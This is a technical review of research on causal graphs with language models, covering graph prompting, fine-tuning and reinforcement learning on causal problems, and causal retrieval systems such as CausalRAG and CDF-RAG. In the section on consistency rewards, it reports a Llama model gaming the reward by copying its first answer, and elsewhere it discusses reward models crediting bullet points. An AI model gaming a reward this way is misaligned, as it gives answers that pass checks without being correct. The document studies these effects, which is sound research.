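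This comparison has a flaw, which Sun and colleagues mention among their limitations. The baseline's instructions for finding colliders omit a condition. Under them, the model should orient X → Z ← Y whenever X and Y are both adjacent to Z but not to each other, without checking whether holding Z fixed separates X and Y. On the question above, this rule would wrongly make C a collider between B and D. The prose version used the same faulty rule. The version with no form had the correct rule and still did not beat its baseline, so the rule alone doesn't explain the gain, at least for Qwen3.6-27B. But nobody tested the correct rule together with a second turn in prose, and the prose version also lacked the list of checks in the second turn. The graph probably accounts for much of the gain, but these controls don't establish how much.

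Removing the PC instructions from the method lowered F1 to 36.2, so the form does not help a model that hasn't been told how to fill it in. Removing constrained decoding instead lowered F1 to 76.9. The constraint raised the share of questions with a usable graph from 74.5% to 97.2%, but the share of usable graphs that were valid CPDAGs stayed at around 80%.

### Whether the answer follows the graph

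A model can write a graph but then ignore it and answer from the original question. To test for this, Sun and colleagues replaced the correct graph for 192 questions with another valid CPDAG, under which the claim had the opposite truth value. When the second turn showed only the graph and the claim, the model changed 90% of its answers. Listing the same edges in a different order changed only 1% of answers, so the model was responding to the graph's content.

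In normal use, however, the second turn also shows the original question. When Sun and colleagues left it visible, the false graph changed only 28% of the answers. Ignoring the graph is sensible if it is wrong, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a model by editing its graph. A doctor might delete a false arrow and get the same answer because the model relied on the original question instead. Hiding the question in the second turn would prevent this, but doing so lowered F1 by about four points in Sun and colleagues' test.

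Other written structures have the same weakness. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited the checklists, queries and program traces that 12 models had written before answering. On a fact-checking test, the models' verdicts matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but matched both before and after an edit only 49% of the time. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on a test about the output of short programs, where the figures were 74% and 16%. Apparently it could work out the output from the code, so it didn't need the trace much. Stronger instructions helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when a separate program computed the answer from the structure.

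Yamin and colleagues found something similar when they asked models about cause and effect in stories. In one story, a charity fundraiser takes place thanks to a wine tasting, which in turn came about because of an art exhibition. GPT-4o tended to assume that events mentioned earlier were the causes, and it also preferred familiar causes to the ones in the story. The researchers therefore had it write a causal graph of the whole story and took the answers directly from the graph. These are the percentages of correct answers for stories made of real sentences from the web:

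| Causal link in the story | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Read from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's prior knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Conflicts with it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

In stories told in reverse order, the advantage vanished when GPT-4o answered from both the story and its graph. The graph evidently helped by keeping the misleading text out of the final step. The gain may also depend on the shape of the graph. Most of the stories described a single chain, so the model only had to put the events in order. In stories with forks and colliders, writing a graph brought no significant improvement.

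### Errors in building and reading

To find out where the remaining errors came from, Sun and colleagues supplied correct graphs, computed by a program, for the second turn. On 128 questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% with the model's own graphs to 96.9%. The entire gain came from six questions for which the model had produced no usable graph. On the other 122, the model gave the same answer with either graph. In two more runs, correct graphs reduced errors from 15 to 5 and from 18 to 4.

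A full run on the benchmark supports the same conclusion. The model wrote a valid CPDAG for 81% of the questions. Of these graphs, 98.4% implied the right answer, and the model's answer agreed with its graph 98.7% of the time. Some valid graphs were incorrect, but the mistakes were often in edges that didn't affect the claim. Most of the remaining errors therefore arose in the first turn, and Sun and colleagues suggest having a program check the graph, or letting the model repair it, before the second turn.

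### Limits of the method

Models that do better without the form gain less from it. F1 rose by 20 points from 39.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 85.4 to 88.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 85.4 to 87.4 for Gemma-4-31B. Larger graphs may leave more room for improvement. In a pilot with random graphs of seven variables, Qwen3.5-27B went from 28.4 to 91.9, but this was a single run on 300 questions.

Forcing a model to fill in the form can also hurt its performance. Sun and colleagues first ran GPT-5.4-mini with a setting that did this, and the model typically reasoned for about 800 tokens on six-variable questions instead of about 5,000. Its F1 fell to 74.7, well below the baseline. Asking for the form in the prompt instead solved the problem. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did equally well either way.

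Sun and colleagues also tried the approach on two tests that don't involve causation. StepGame describes where objects are relative to one another and asks about two of them. CLUTRR tells a story about a family and asks how two people are related. The model was shown only the description or story in the first turn and only the question in the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two versions of GPT-5.6.

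| Test and model | Direct answer | Prose first | Graph first | Correct graph supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame, Terra | 99.7 | 70.6 | 83.1 | 94.2 |
| StepGame, Luna | 99.4 | 19.4 | 71.4 | 98.1 |
| CLUTRR, Terra | 69.1 | 70.6 | 17.8 | 34.1 |
| CLUTRR, Luna | 68.4 | 55.0 | 22.2 | 34.1 |

On StepGame, the model did better with a graph of the story than with a prose record, but it did best when it answered directly. When it wrote a graph or prose first, anything left out of that first turn was lost to the second, which gave direct answers an advantage. The failure on CLUTRR has another cause, since even correct graphs led to the right answer only a third of the time. Usually no single edge gives the relation between two people, so the model has to combine several, for example to work out that a mother's sister is an aunt. When it answered wrongly from a correct graph, it usually said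 there was no relation.

### From the graph to the outcome

Answering counterfactual questions also requires more than looking up an edge. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) split these questions into four tasks: identify the variables, draw the graph, identify the intervention, and work out its result. For each task, they gave the model the correct results of the earlier tasks. Their 11 datasets include text, pictures, arithmetic and code.

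Models drew the graphs well, mostly with F1 scores above 90, but the task was easier because the graphs followed one template with a treatment, a background variable, a mediator and an outcome. Predicting the outcome was much harder, even with the correct graph. GPT-5 scored between 69 and 88, depending on the dataset, and Llama 4 Scout between 39 and 64. In tests on four of the models, including Llama 4 Scout, chain-of-thought prompting added only two to five points.

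Yang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the capacity to reason along causal chains, but their example suggests another explanation for some of the errors. In it, a student from a low-income family has no tutor, studies five hours a week and scores 78. With a tutor, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. In the graph, tutoring affects study time and both affect the score, but calculating the nine hours or the score of 85 requires the functions of an SCM. A model that guesses different numbers may therefore still have followed the arrows correctly.

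The objection does not apply to the arithmetic questions, which ask for the result of a calculation in a different number base. The rule is known, so the graph leaves nothing unspecified. GPT-5 scored 83 on these questions and Llama 4 Scout scored 52. This suggests that many of the errors were in carrying out the steps, which writing down the graph does not help with.

### How to write the graph

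The same graph can appear in a prompt in many forms. The hospital graph could be written as three sentences ("severity affects treatment", and so on), a list of each variable's parents, or a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the row's variable causes the column's. In *CausalGraph2LLM*, Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz (2024) compared seven formats by asking models to find the parents, children, mediators and confounders in a graph.

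The format changed performance by up to about 60%. The small model Mistral-7B scored an F1 of 0.21 at finding mediators when the graph was in JSON, and 0.46 when it was in either of two formats made for graphs. The table of zeros and ones generally gave the worst results. With that format, even GPT-4 did little better than chance when asked whether an intervention on one variable would change another. The best format also depended on the question. JSON made parents easy to find, probably because the researchers' JSON listed each variable's parents.

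Models did better when a graph about insurance or intensive care kept its real variable names than when the names were random. But with real names, GPT-4 sometimes reported arrows that were plausible but not in the graph, and performance fell when Sheth and colleagues reversed all the arrows. A user whose graph contradicts common belief therefore has reason to check that the model has not replaced it with the usual one.

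These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive. Sun and colleagues found that reordering the edges hardly affected Qwen3.5-27B, but they did not compare different formats.

### Graphs built from memory

All the methods so far start from a text that determines the graph, or at least its equivalence class. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, deal with questions that come with no such text, such as whether a change in X would make Y more or less likely. The language model has to supply every arrow from its own knowledge. The method has four stages:

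1. The model extracts X and Y from the question.
2. Starting from X, it proposes up to three effects of each variable and marks each arrow as an increase or a decrease. It keeps the two variables that look most likely to lead to Y and repeats the process, for up to four steps.
3. It judges each arrow on the paths from X to Y by asking whether changing the cause would change the effect. A program multiplies the scores along each path and drops paths that score below 0.6.
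4. The program multiplies the signs along each path to see whether X raises or lowers Y, and adds up the scores on each side. If the result is unclear, the model sees the surviving paths and decides.

Lan and colleagues tested this on three small models and three sets of 100 to 212 questions. The method beat direct answers, chain of thought and two more elaborate prompts in all nine combinations of model and question set, by between 1 and 28.5 points. But the scores count the best of several attempts, and some of the competing prompts' results were worse than a coin flip. For example, Mistral-7B answered only 31% of one set correctly when asked directly.

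A more basic problem is that the answers to the medical questions describe associations. Lan and colleagues took them from patient records by comparing how common a disease is among patients with and without a given symptom or other finding. One question asks whether the absence of fatigue and muscle aches makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The expected answer is "less", which is right as a diagnosis. But the disease causes the symptoms, so removing them would not change whether the patient has it. The correct answer to a question about intervention is "no effect", which was not an option.

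The method answered "less", based on three paths. The first linked the absence of symptoms to worse overall health, and better health to a higher probability of Chagas disease. Both arrows have the wrong sign, so the errors cancel. Another path included an arrow from a higher probability of infection to a lower probability of the disease. The arrows on the retained paths still scored about 0.9 to 1.0 in the third stage, where the model rated its own proposals. A reader can at least see from the written graph that the answer depends on wrong arrows, which the accuracy figure would not show.

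When paths in a graph conflict, signs and confidence scores cannot determine the overall effect, even if every arrow is correct. In the hospital's second graph, treatment helps recovery directly but also makes severe illness more likely, which harms recovery. If the model gave every arrow a confidence score of 0.9, the direct path would score 0.9 and the path through severity 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which would suggest that treatment makes recovery more likely. In fact, treatment lowers the probability of recovery by 0.14, because the direct path raises it by 0.10 and the path through severity lowers it by 0.24. These effect sizes have to come from the hospital's records.

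## Training models to build and use causal graphs

Prompting a language model for a causal graph doesn't change its weights, so the user has to repeat the instructions with every question. The alternative is to train the model on causal problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

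### Learning to write a graph

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CDCR-SFT, a supervised fine-tuning method that teaches models to draw a causal graph and then reason from it. To create training examples, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 questions from the CLadder benchmark with their formal solutions. For each question, R1 wrote a graph, an explanation based on it, and a yes-or-no answer. If the answer was wrong, R1 tried again, up to 15 times. This produced 6,357 examples. The researchers then shuffled the order of the nodes and edges to expand the dataset, called CausalDR, to 25,368 examples without adding new questions.

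The check covered only the final answer, so a faulty explanation could pass. In the example that Li and colleagues print, however, R1's explanation is more accurate than CLadder's own. A husband's decision to set an alarm affects whether his wife sets it, and both decisions affect whether it rings. The question is whether the husband's decision makes the alarm more likely to ring, apart from its effect through his wife. R1 correctly computes 0.26 × 0.33 + 0.74 × 0.32 = 0.32, where 0.26 and 0.74 are the probabilities of the wife's two choices when the husband does not set the alarm. CLadder's working has the wrong numbers in this sum but gives the right result.

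The training target is one text S, made up of the graph, the reasoning and the answer. With X as the question and s_t as the t-th token of S, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log P(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, X)

Li and colleagues write that this loss corrects reversed arrows and missing variables, but it does so only because a wrong arrow differs from the target by a few tokens. The loss has no separate term for the graph's structure, so a reversed arrow may increase the loss no more than an unexpected adjective does.

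The researchers kept the model's original weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters. An adapter adds to a weight matrix W the product BA of two narrow matrices, which together contain far fewer numbers than W. They also mixed in 10,000 general instructions with answers to keep the model from losing its other abilities.

After this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.33% of CLadder questions correctly. The best prompting method, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, reached 72.88%. On counterfactual questions the scores were 93.06% and 65.31%.

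These high scores come from a narrow test. Li and colleagues separated the training and test questions by story and graph identifiers, but one generator produced all of them, with the same question types and similar wording. CausalDR has only twelve graph shapes. On WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process described in a paragraph, the score rose from 52.36% to 55.66%, or seven more correct answers out of 212.

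The gain on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can tell invented information from facts, was also small. Llama's score rose from 51.73% with the best prompt to 54.93%, and guessing should score about 50%. Li and colleagues also cite a gain of more than 11 points, but they measure it against a prompting method that scored 43.40%.

### Was it the graph?

Li and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with only the answers, keeping the other settings the same. These are the percentages of correct answers on CLadder:

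| Model | Best prompt, no training | Trained on answers only | Trained on graph, reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.88 | 87.25 | 95.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.29 | 74.87 | 92.44 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.26 | 69.57 | 72.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.60 | 67.58 | 92.76 |

Nearly two thirds of Llama's gain came without any graph, while most of the gain for Mistral and the DeepSeek model required the longer target. Li and colleagues conclude that structured causal reasoning explains the difference, but their control removed both the graph and the reasoning text. A model that has learned to answer immediately cannot work through the arithmetic first, whether or not a graph would have helped. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained on the same worked solutions in prose, without a graph.

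Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, made that comparison, though for arithmetic and logical proofs. Their graphs show which calculation or inference depends on which, and they do not describe causes in the world. The table gives average scores for four small models, in per cent:

| Test | Answers only | Prose reasoning | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic with redefined operators | 0 | 24 | 33 |
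| Generated arithmetic problems | 44 | 49 | 47 |
| Competition mathematics | 26 | 40 | 14 |
| Science proofs | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Proofs from facts and rules | 24 | 48 | 48 |

Graphs clearly outperformed prose on the first test but did clearly worse on competition mathematics. On the arithmetic tests, a program also executed the graph, so the model didn't have to do the calculation. Judging by these results, much of the gain from CDCR-SFT could have come from the worked reasoning. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its models, which process images and text, learned to give more plausible causal answers even when the researchers removed the causal chains from the training data.

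Training may make a model rely more on a causal graph. *Learning to Deny* (2026) gave language models a causal graph for judging whether an action takes place, then shuffled its edges. The shuffling made little difference before fine-tuning, but afterwards it lowered accuracy in most cases. In some of their experiments, Senatorov and colleagues rewarded models for stating the same answer that a program gets by executing the graph. They report that the models then relied more on their graphs, a reliance that was often missing when graphs in prompts were edited.

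### Rewarding the right answer

Chen and colleagues generated questions with known answers from random ten-variable SCMs and compared five ways of training models on them. The questions cover seven quantities, including the average effect of a treatment, its direct effect, and the probability that a cause was necessary for an outcome. Each question states the graph's arrows and the relevant probabilities, and the model must answer with a yes or no and a number to four decimal places.

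All five methods started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had been given a little supervised training, called the "cold start". One method was further supervised training on 3,500 worked solutions. DPO and KTO trained the model on a fixed collection of good and bad solutions. PPO and GRPO had the model write new solutions throughout training and rewarded only the final answer and the format. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same question, while PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected score.

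These are the percentages of correct answers on CaLM, an existing benchmark, and on two altered versions of it:

| Training | CaLM | Questions that need back-door adjustment | Two necessary facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 51.0 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
| Supervised | 70.2 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 39.0 | 55.3 |
| KTO | 57.4 | 38.2 | 56.6 |
| PPO | 92.1 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 |

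In the last column, the correct response is that information is missing. When Chen and colleagues also removed the sentence that names the quantity to calculate, models trained with PPO and GRPO still averaged 89.6%, while those trained with supervised learning fell to 39.5%. The PPO and GRPO models had evidently learned to work out which calculation a question called for. Their training did not reward writing a graph; the causal graph was in the program that made the questions and computed the answers.

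OpenAI's o3, a much larger model from 2025, scored only 55.4% on CaLM, but the comparison overstates the advantage of Chen and colleagues' models. Their training set copied CaLM's method of construction, so the models could also learn its conventions. In the example they print, "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion, with no confounding. The question is whether the cases with low congestion would have been more likely to have high appearance if congestion had been high. They would have been less likely, but the answer key gives "yes" and 0.3847 because it subtracts in the opposite order. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the GRPO model 90%. If the key reverses the subtraction in the other questions too, o3 lost marks for correct answers.

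Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found limits to the benefits of reinforcement learning. They gave models complete structural causal models of ten variables and accepted only answers within 0.01 of the true probabilities. For models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning beat supervised training on questions about association and intervention. It made the models less likely to treat an intervention as an observation and more likely to sum out variables one or two at a time, which avoids long, error-prone formulas.

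Reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training for the 3-billion-parameter model. The small model's calculations had rarely succeeded, so it learned to skip them and guess. Reinforcement learning also did worse on counterfactuals at every model size. In the solutions Lu and colleagues read, the models never tried to infer the noise (the abduction step), and a hint about how to do so barely helped.

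Their main comparison has the same weakness as the answers-only control for CDCR-SFT. The supervised models had to answer immediately, while the others could reason first. On association and intervention, a 32-billion-parameter model without the extra training beat a supervised model when only the former could reason before answering.

### Counterfactuals in computer programs

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) let both kinds of trained model reason before answering questions about short programs with a hidden variable. One program draws a whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

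Suppose a run with x = 10 returned −4, and the model is asked what that run would have returned with x = 20. The model has to infer that r was 6, set x to 20, and compute 6 × 20 = 120. Some programs return only the remainder after a division, so several values of r may fit, and the model must list every possible answer.

The researchers trained small models on programs with simple if-else conditions. For supervised training, the models copied the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For reinforcement learning, they received a reward only if their list of answers was exactly right. These are the percentages of exactly right answers for Qwen2.5-7B:

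| | Simple conditions | Longer conditions | Three hidden variables | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Supervised | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| The larger model | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |

Reinforcement learning carried over to unfamiliar programs better than supervised training did. It also improved results on arithmetic word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unmentioned service fee, where supervised training failed. But on the familiar programs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did much better after supervised training (44.4%) than after reinforcement learning (20.2%).

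The 8.1% on loops is also very low. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the models' plans and calculations separately. After reinforcement learning, the models usually planned the three steps correctly, even for unfamiliar programs. But they often made mistakes carrying out the steps on loops and on programs with three hidden variables.

### Rewarding consistency

All of this training requires known answers. Lin and colleagues tried to train without them by using their consistency check as a reward. The model is rewarded if its first answer to a question matches its third, which it gives after changing a premise and then undoing the change. They trained adapters this way on batches of test questions, without showing the model the correct answers.

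On school arithmetic problems with altered premises, this raised accuracy slightly more than discarding inconsistent attempts, which took an average of 3.97 attempts per question. Qwen models were an exception on one kind of alteration, because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning. On altered Python programs, the check helped Llama models but made the others worse.

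Some failures came from undoing the change incorrectly. In one problem, a child has 62 toys, and the model Phi-4 correctly found that 14 were bouncy balls. It then changed the total to 70. When it changed the total back to 62, it also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6 and got 16 balls, so the check rightly rejected the attempt.

A model trained with a reward may also learn to copy its first answer. Lin and colleagues trained one Llama model for longer than usual to observe this. In the problem it was given, Randolph is five years older than Sydney and would reveal his age only if he were at least 63 years older than her. Otherwise, his age should count as 0. The model answered 55, his real age. By the third question, it had reasoned that the rule called for a random number, but it answered 55 again. Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early. Generating the three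 answers separately would also make copying harder but would require more computation.

### Giving hidden units a causal role

An older method, interchange intervention training, trains a network's internal calculations to follow an SCM. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. A researcher writes an SCM for the task and assigns a group of hidden units to each of its intermediate variables. As the network processes one input (the base), the researcher replaces one group's values with those it had for another input (the source). The researcher then makes the same swap in the SCM and trains the network to give the SCM's output.

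Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It is correct for all four possible inputs. The SCM has one variable for each input, so h₁ should represent only x₁ and h₂ only x₂.

Replacing h₂ for the base (1, 0) with its value for the source (0, 1) gives the SCM a 1 from each input, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95 and outputs "false". It fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%. One training step on a failed swap raised this to 100% without changing the network's outputs for ordinary inputs.

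Geiger and colleagues also used the method to train BERT, an early language model, to judge how two sentences are related. In all their experiments, it did better than adding training data generated from the SCM. However, units outside the assigned groups could still influence the answer, a gap that *InterpBench* (2024) closes by adding a penalty for such influence. *CAuSE* (2025) uses interchange training to produce explanations that follow a classifier's actual decisions.

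The method requires someone to write down the right SCM first, which is easy for two inputs but much harder for open conversation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the usual accuracy score compares only outputs after a swap, not the SCM's mechanisms or graph. Two SCMs with different mechanisms or graphs would therefore get the same score if they always gave the same outputs after the swaps.

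### Causal graphs of a preference

When no program can check an answer, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If the answers people prefer tend to have more bullet points, the reward model may give higher scores to answers with bullet points. In a causal graph of people's choices, accuracy might have an arrow into the choice, while bullet points are only correlated with it.

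*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses this distinction to make training data. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, then rewrites answers so that the original and the rewrite differ mainly in one of those qualities. Other training pairs match two answers with an unrelated question and are labeled "tie". Because neither answer is relevant, the reward model learns not to give credit for bullet points alone. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) classifies the rewritten pairs as a way to strengthen the arrows from the qualities that should matter, and contrasts them with methods that weaken the arrows from irrelevant ones.

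A rewrite that improves accuracy may also lengthen the answer, so length can still correlate with the preferred version. The tie pairs partly compensate for this, but they cannot correct the list of qualities, which comes from a language model. If the list omits something people care about, none of the rewritten pairs will teach the reward model to value it.

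## Causal graphs for retrieving documents

A language model's training cannot cover documents written later, such as next week's hospital memos. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) splits documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It embeds the question the same way and puts the passages with the closest embeddings in the prompt, and the language model uses them to answer.

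A causal index adds a causal graph and links each arrow to the passage that states it. The system can then fetch passages whose arrows lie on a causal path to or from the event in the question, regardless of how the passages are worded.

Suppose a manager asks why patients on Ward 6 waited so long for treatment in March. The hospital's archive contains these passages:

- Patients on Ward 6 waited three hours for treatment in March.
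- The hospital aims to treat patients on Ward 6 within an hour.
- Nurses had to wait for late infusions.
- Infusions left the pharmacy late because its clean room had to close.
- The clean room had to close after a pipe burst.

A similarity search would probably rank the first two passages highest, since they share the most words with the question, but neither gives a reason. A causal index would contain the path burst pipe → closed clean room → late infusions → longer waits. Following the arrows backwards from the longer waits, the system would find the other three passages, including the one about the pipe.

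The arrows may not be essential, since an undirected graph of related things would also lead from the waits to the infusions and on to the pharmacy. The arrows represent causal claims in the memos, so the index would return the same path even if the claim about the pipe were wrong.

### CausalRAG

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CausalRAG*, describe an early system of this kind. It has six stages:

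1. Extraction: a language model reads the documents and lists entities and concepts as nodes, and relationships between them as edges.
2. Matching: a program finds the k nodes whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
3. Expansion: from those nodes, it follows edges for up to s steps and collects everything it reaches.
4. Path selection: a language model reads the collected nodes and edges and picks out the causal paths.
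5. Summary: the model describes these paths in a report, with an assessment of the evidence for them.
6. Answer: the model answers the question from the report, with instructions to leave out irrelevant material and make nothing up.

In the Ward 6 example, a search from the longer waits needs s = 3 to reach the burst pipe. With s = 2 it would stop at the closed clean room.

The edges from the first stage can represent any kind of relationship. Causation matters only at the fourth stage, when the model sorts material the program has already retrieved, so the model cannot recover a cause that the expansion missed.

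Wang and colleagues compared CausalRAG with several other systems, setting k and s to 3. CausalRAG scored 92.86 out of 100 for context precision, the share of retrieved material that is relevant to the question. GraphRAG, a widely used system that groups its graph's nodes into communities, scored 89.18 when it searched individual nodes and 66.67 when it searched community summaries. HippoRAG2, which ranks material by its connections in a graph, scored 73.72. For faithfulness, or consistency with the documents, CausalRAG scored 78.00 and HippoRAG2 scored 67.36. CausalRAG's context recall was 49.46, so it missed about half of the relevant material, though GraphRAG's search of individual nodes found less (41.54).

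The test was small. The academic texts totaled 21,285 tokens, which GPT-4o-mini, the model behind all the systems, could have read in a single prompt. The published percentages for each field are consistent with a set of 98 documents, which would average about 217 tokens each, the length of an abstract. A language model wrote five questions about each document. The questions did not have to concern causes, and one asks what accuracy a method achieved for boron. Ragas, a program that uses a language model to judge results, produced the scores.

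The researchers also did not test CausalRAG without the path selection, so a summary that kept whatever seemed relevant, causal or not, might have done as well. Retrieving more material did help, as the average score rose from 0.534 with k = s = 1 to 0.824 with k = s = 5.

### A loop of rewriting and checking

Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *CDF-RAG*, put causal arrows into the index itself. A small classifier marks pairs of causes and effects in sentences, and GPT-4 rewords each pair or rejects it as implausible. The remaining pairs form a directed graph. When a question arrives, the system works through a loop:

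- Rewriting: a program trained by reinforcement learning decides whether to expand the question, simplify it or split it up. For example, a question about why diabetes leads to kidney failure in ageing populations becomes four, one of which asks how high blood sugar damages the kidneys over time. The reward favours relevant results, long causal paths, closeness to the original question and answers without invented claims.
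- Retrieval: the system fetches passages with similar embeddings and also follows arrows in the graph.
- Checking: after the model has written an answer, the system calculates the share of the retrieved arrows that the answer respects. If it retrieved five arrows and the answer is consistent with four, the score is 0.8. If the score is below a threshold, the model answers again under stricter instructions. A second check looks for claims that the retrieved material does not support.

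The causal check keeps the answer consistent with the index, even when the index is wrong. If the index contains a false arrow, a correct answer that contradicts that arrow scores lower, and the model may have to replace the answer with a wrong one.

These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-4. Gym-RAG, the strongest rival, trains its search with rewards and has no causal graph.

| Benchmark | CDF-RAG | Gym-RAG | CausalRAG |
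|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 89 | 78 | 71 |
| CosmosQA | 89 | 82 | 76 |
| MedQA | 92 | 83 | 79 |
| MedMCQA | 94 | 78 | 72 |

CausalRAG did worse than Gym-RAG on all four benchmarks, and also worse than two other systems without causal graphs. Adding a causal step evidently does not always improve answers.

CDF-RAG's lead is hard to interpret because Khatibi and colleagues built its graph from the same four benchmarks used to test it, so the graph may contain the very links being tested. They also report that on MedMCQA, everything the system retrieved with GPT-4 lay on a correct causal path, but GPT-4 had verified both the index and the graph that defined "correct".

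Their ablation started from ordinary RAG and added one component at a time. F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.74 with question rewriting, to 0.78 with the causal graph, to 0.82 with rewriting of the retrieved knowledge, and to 0.86 with correction of unsupported claims. The causal graph accounted for 0.04 of the total gain of 0.18. They did not test a graph with other kinds of links, so this result shows the benefit of adding a graph but not whether its links need to be causal.

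### Shortcuts between distant topics

In a large collection, the graph tends to form dense clusters, or modules. The memos about the pipe might be in a module on building maintenance, and a search that starts among the wards could run out of steps before reaching them. *CausalRAG2* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds shortcuts between modules.

The program divides the graph into modules and groups those into larger modules, and a language model summarizes each one. The model then reads the summaries of two modules and judges whether a causal connection between them is plausible. If so, the program links them with a "causal gate". The gates have no direction, so a gate between maintenance and pharmacy does not show which affects the other.

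The search starts from the entities and modules that best match the question, then moves to the neighbour with the highest gain:

gain = similarity to the question × 0.7^t × w

Here t is the number of steps so far, and w is 1.2 for a gate, 1.0 for a move between levels of the hierarchy and 0.8 for an ordinary edge. For a node with a similarity of 0.5 after two steps, the gain is 0.29 through a gate and 0.20 through an ordinary edge. A language model then divides the results into causal and spurious items, and the answer draws only on the causal ones. The model is prompted to list the "least important items as the spurious information". A real but minor cause would therefore count as spurious, although the word usually means an association without causation.

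Wang and colleagues tested CausalRAG2 on HolisQA, a set of questions they generated from 2025 papers in five academic fields. It had the highest F1 in every field, but it led LeanRAG, which organises its graph by similarity of meaning, by only 1.0 to 3.2 points. It led LeanRAG by 12 to 16 points on three of five older benchmarks and by less than half a point on the other two.

In the ablation, adding the hierarchy or the gates alone retrieved more of the relevant material but made the answers worse, because it also retrieved more irrelevant material. All the measures improved only when the filter was included to remove the irrelevant material.

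The filter's decisions also depend on the model. When the researchers ran it three times on the same questions, the average overlap between the selections (1 means identical) was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, 0.96 for Qwen3-4B and 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B. They attribute Llama's low figure to its small size, but Qwen3-4B is not much larger and was more consistent than the 120-billion-parameter model.

### Causal links or any links?

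The most direct evidence on whether causal labels matter comes from a comparison of different gates. Wang and colleagues replaced the causal gates with the same number of gates between random modules, or between modules with similar summaries. They also added random gates to the causal ones, and removed some of the causal ones. These are the results on 500 computer science questions:

| Gates | F1 | Context recall | Answer relevancy |
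|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 31.62 | 60.98 | 58.31 |
| Causal, plus 25% random gates | 27.87 | 60.36 | 52.65 |
| Causal, with 25% removed | 28.60 | 57.26 | 54.23 |
| Between similar modules | 24.87 | 59.37 | 47.14 |
| Random | 23.86 | 59.26 | 46.65 |

The causal gates clearly did best, and two experts judged 191 of 200 sampled gates to be valid. But ordinary RAG, which uses no graph, reached an F1 of 28.87 on the full set of computer science questions. The random and similarity gates therefore seem to have hurt performance, which makes the causal gates look better. Only the causal gates had a language model read both summaries and decide whether a link made sense. A fairer control would have the same model choose pairs of modules that are useful to read together, without any mention of causes.

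*Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, 2026) compares a causal index with indexes that link entities of every kind. To build the causal index, a language model draws up a fixed list of types of quantity, such as the efficacy of a treatment, and then adds only causal arrows between quantities of those types. The system uses the graph only to select passages and doesn't pass it to the model that answers. Selecting passages this way raised scores by six percentage points over searching by embeddings alone. On 2,062 medical questions, however, the system scored 0.679 for correctness, against 0.673 for LightRAG and 0.690 for Fast-GraphRAG, neither of which restricts its graph to causal links. On questions about novels, the unrestricted graphs did better.

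These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a graph at all. The causal graph had the separate advantage of being smaller, with 1,064 nodes compared with about 5,000 in the others. Saouda and colleagues point out that an expert could read the whole causal graph and correct a wrong arrow.

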